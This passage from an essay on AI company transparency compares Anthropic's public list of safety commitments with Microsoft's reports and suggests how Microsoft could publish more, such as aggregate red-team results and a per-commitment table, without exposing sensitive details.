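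### Anthropic's list of commitments

Anthropic reports on its promises more simply, on a web page that, according to Wang and colleagues, lists every commitment it has made and the actions it took for each. The page also shows where promises to different governments overlap, so a reader can see that one safety test may count toward several of them.

Readers can learn much more from Microsoft's reports about how the company organizes its work than they could from a simple list like Anthropic's, which also has no equivalent of the case studies. But a reader who wants to know what Microsoft did about a particular promise has to search three reports and often other documents. The White House commitments, Microsoft's own fourteen commitments and the 2024 frontier commitments also overlap, so a list like Anthropic's would be especially useful.

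A company can still give itself too much credit in such a list. Meta, for example, claimed it had met the commitment to share information by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they thought the commitment called for sharing more than the public already gets. Even so, outsiders can dispute a specific claim about a specific promise more easily than a general description of good practice.

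### What Microsoft could safely publish

Microsoft has good reasons not to publish everything. In 2023 it promised to disclose vulnerabilities in its AI, except information that could put customers, suppliers, partners or competitors in "imminent danger", and it made a similar exception for red-team summaries. Some information also belongs partly to customers, governments or other developers, so Microsoft may not be free to publish it.

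There is also a case for keeping the report readable, since a full list of test results would make it useless to most people. Microsoft has supported research on what information different readers need and when.

These reasons apply mostly to details, such as the exact prompt that gets past a filter. An attacker can use that prompt but learns very little from the fact that 3% of prompts got past. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about model weights. They accept that complete openness could weaken security, but at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of their three questions about weights, so other companies could probably publish more without putting their models at risk.

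Very small totals could reveal who a customer is. If Microsoft reported refusing one project for a bank, people in the industry might guess which bank it was. Microsoft could avoid this by giving one total for all industries, or by writing "fewer than five" for low numbers. Health agencies often do the same with rare diseases.

Microsoft could end the report with a table that has a row for each of the eight commitments. Each row would show what the company did that year, one result and who outside the company had checked it. If Microsoft had to keep the result secret, it could give the reason there. The table would take about a page, so length isn't a serious obstacle.
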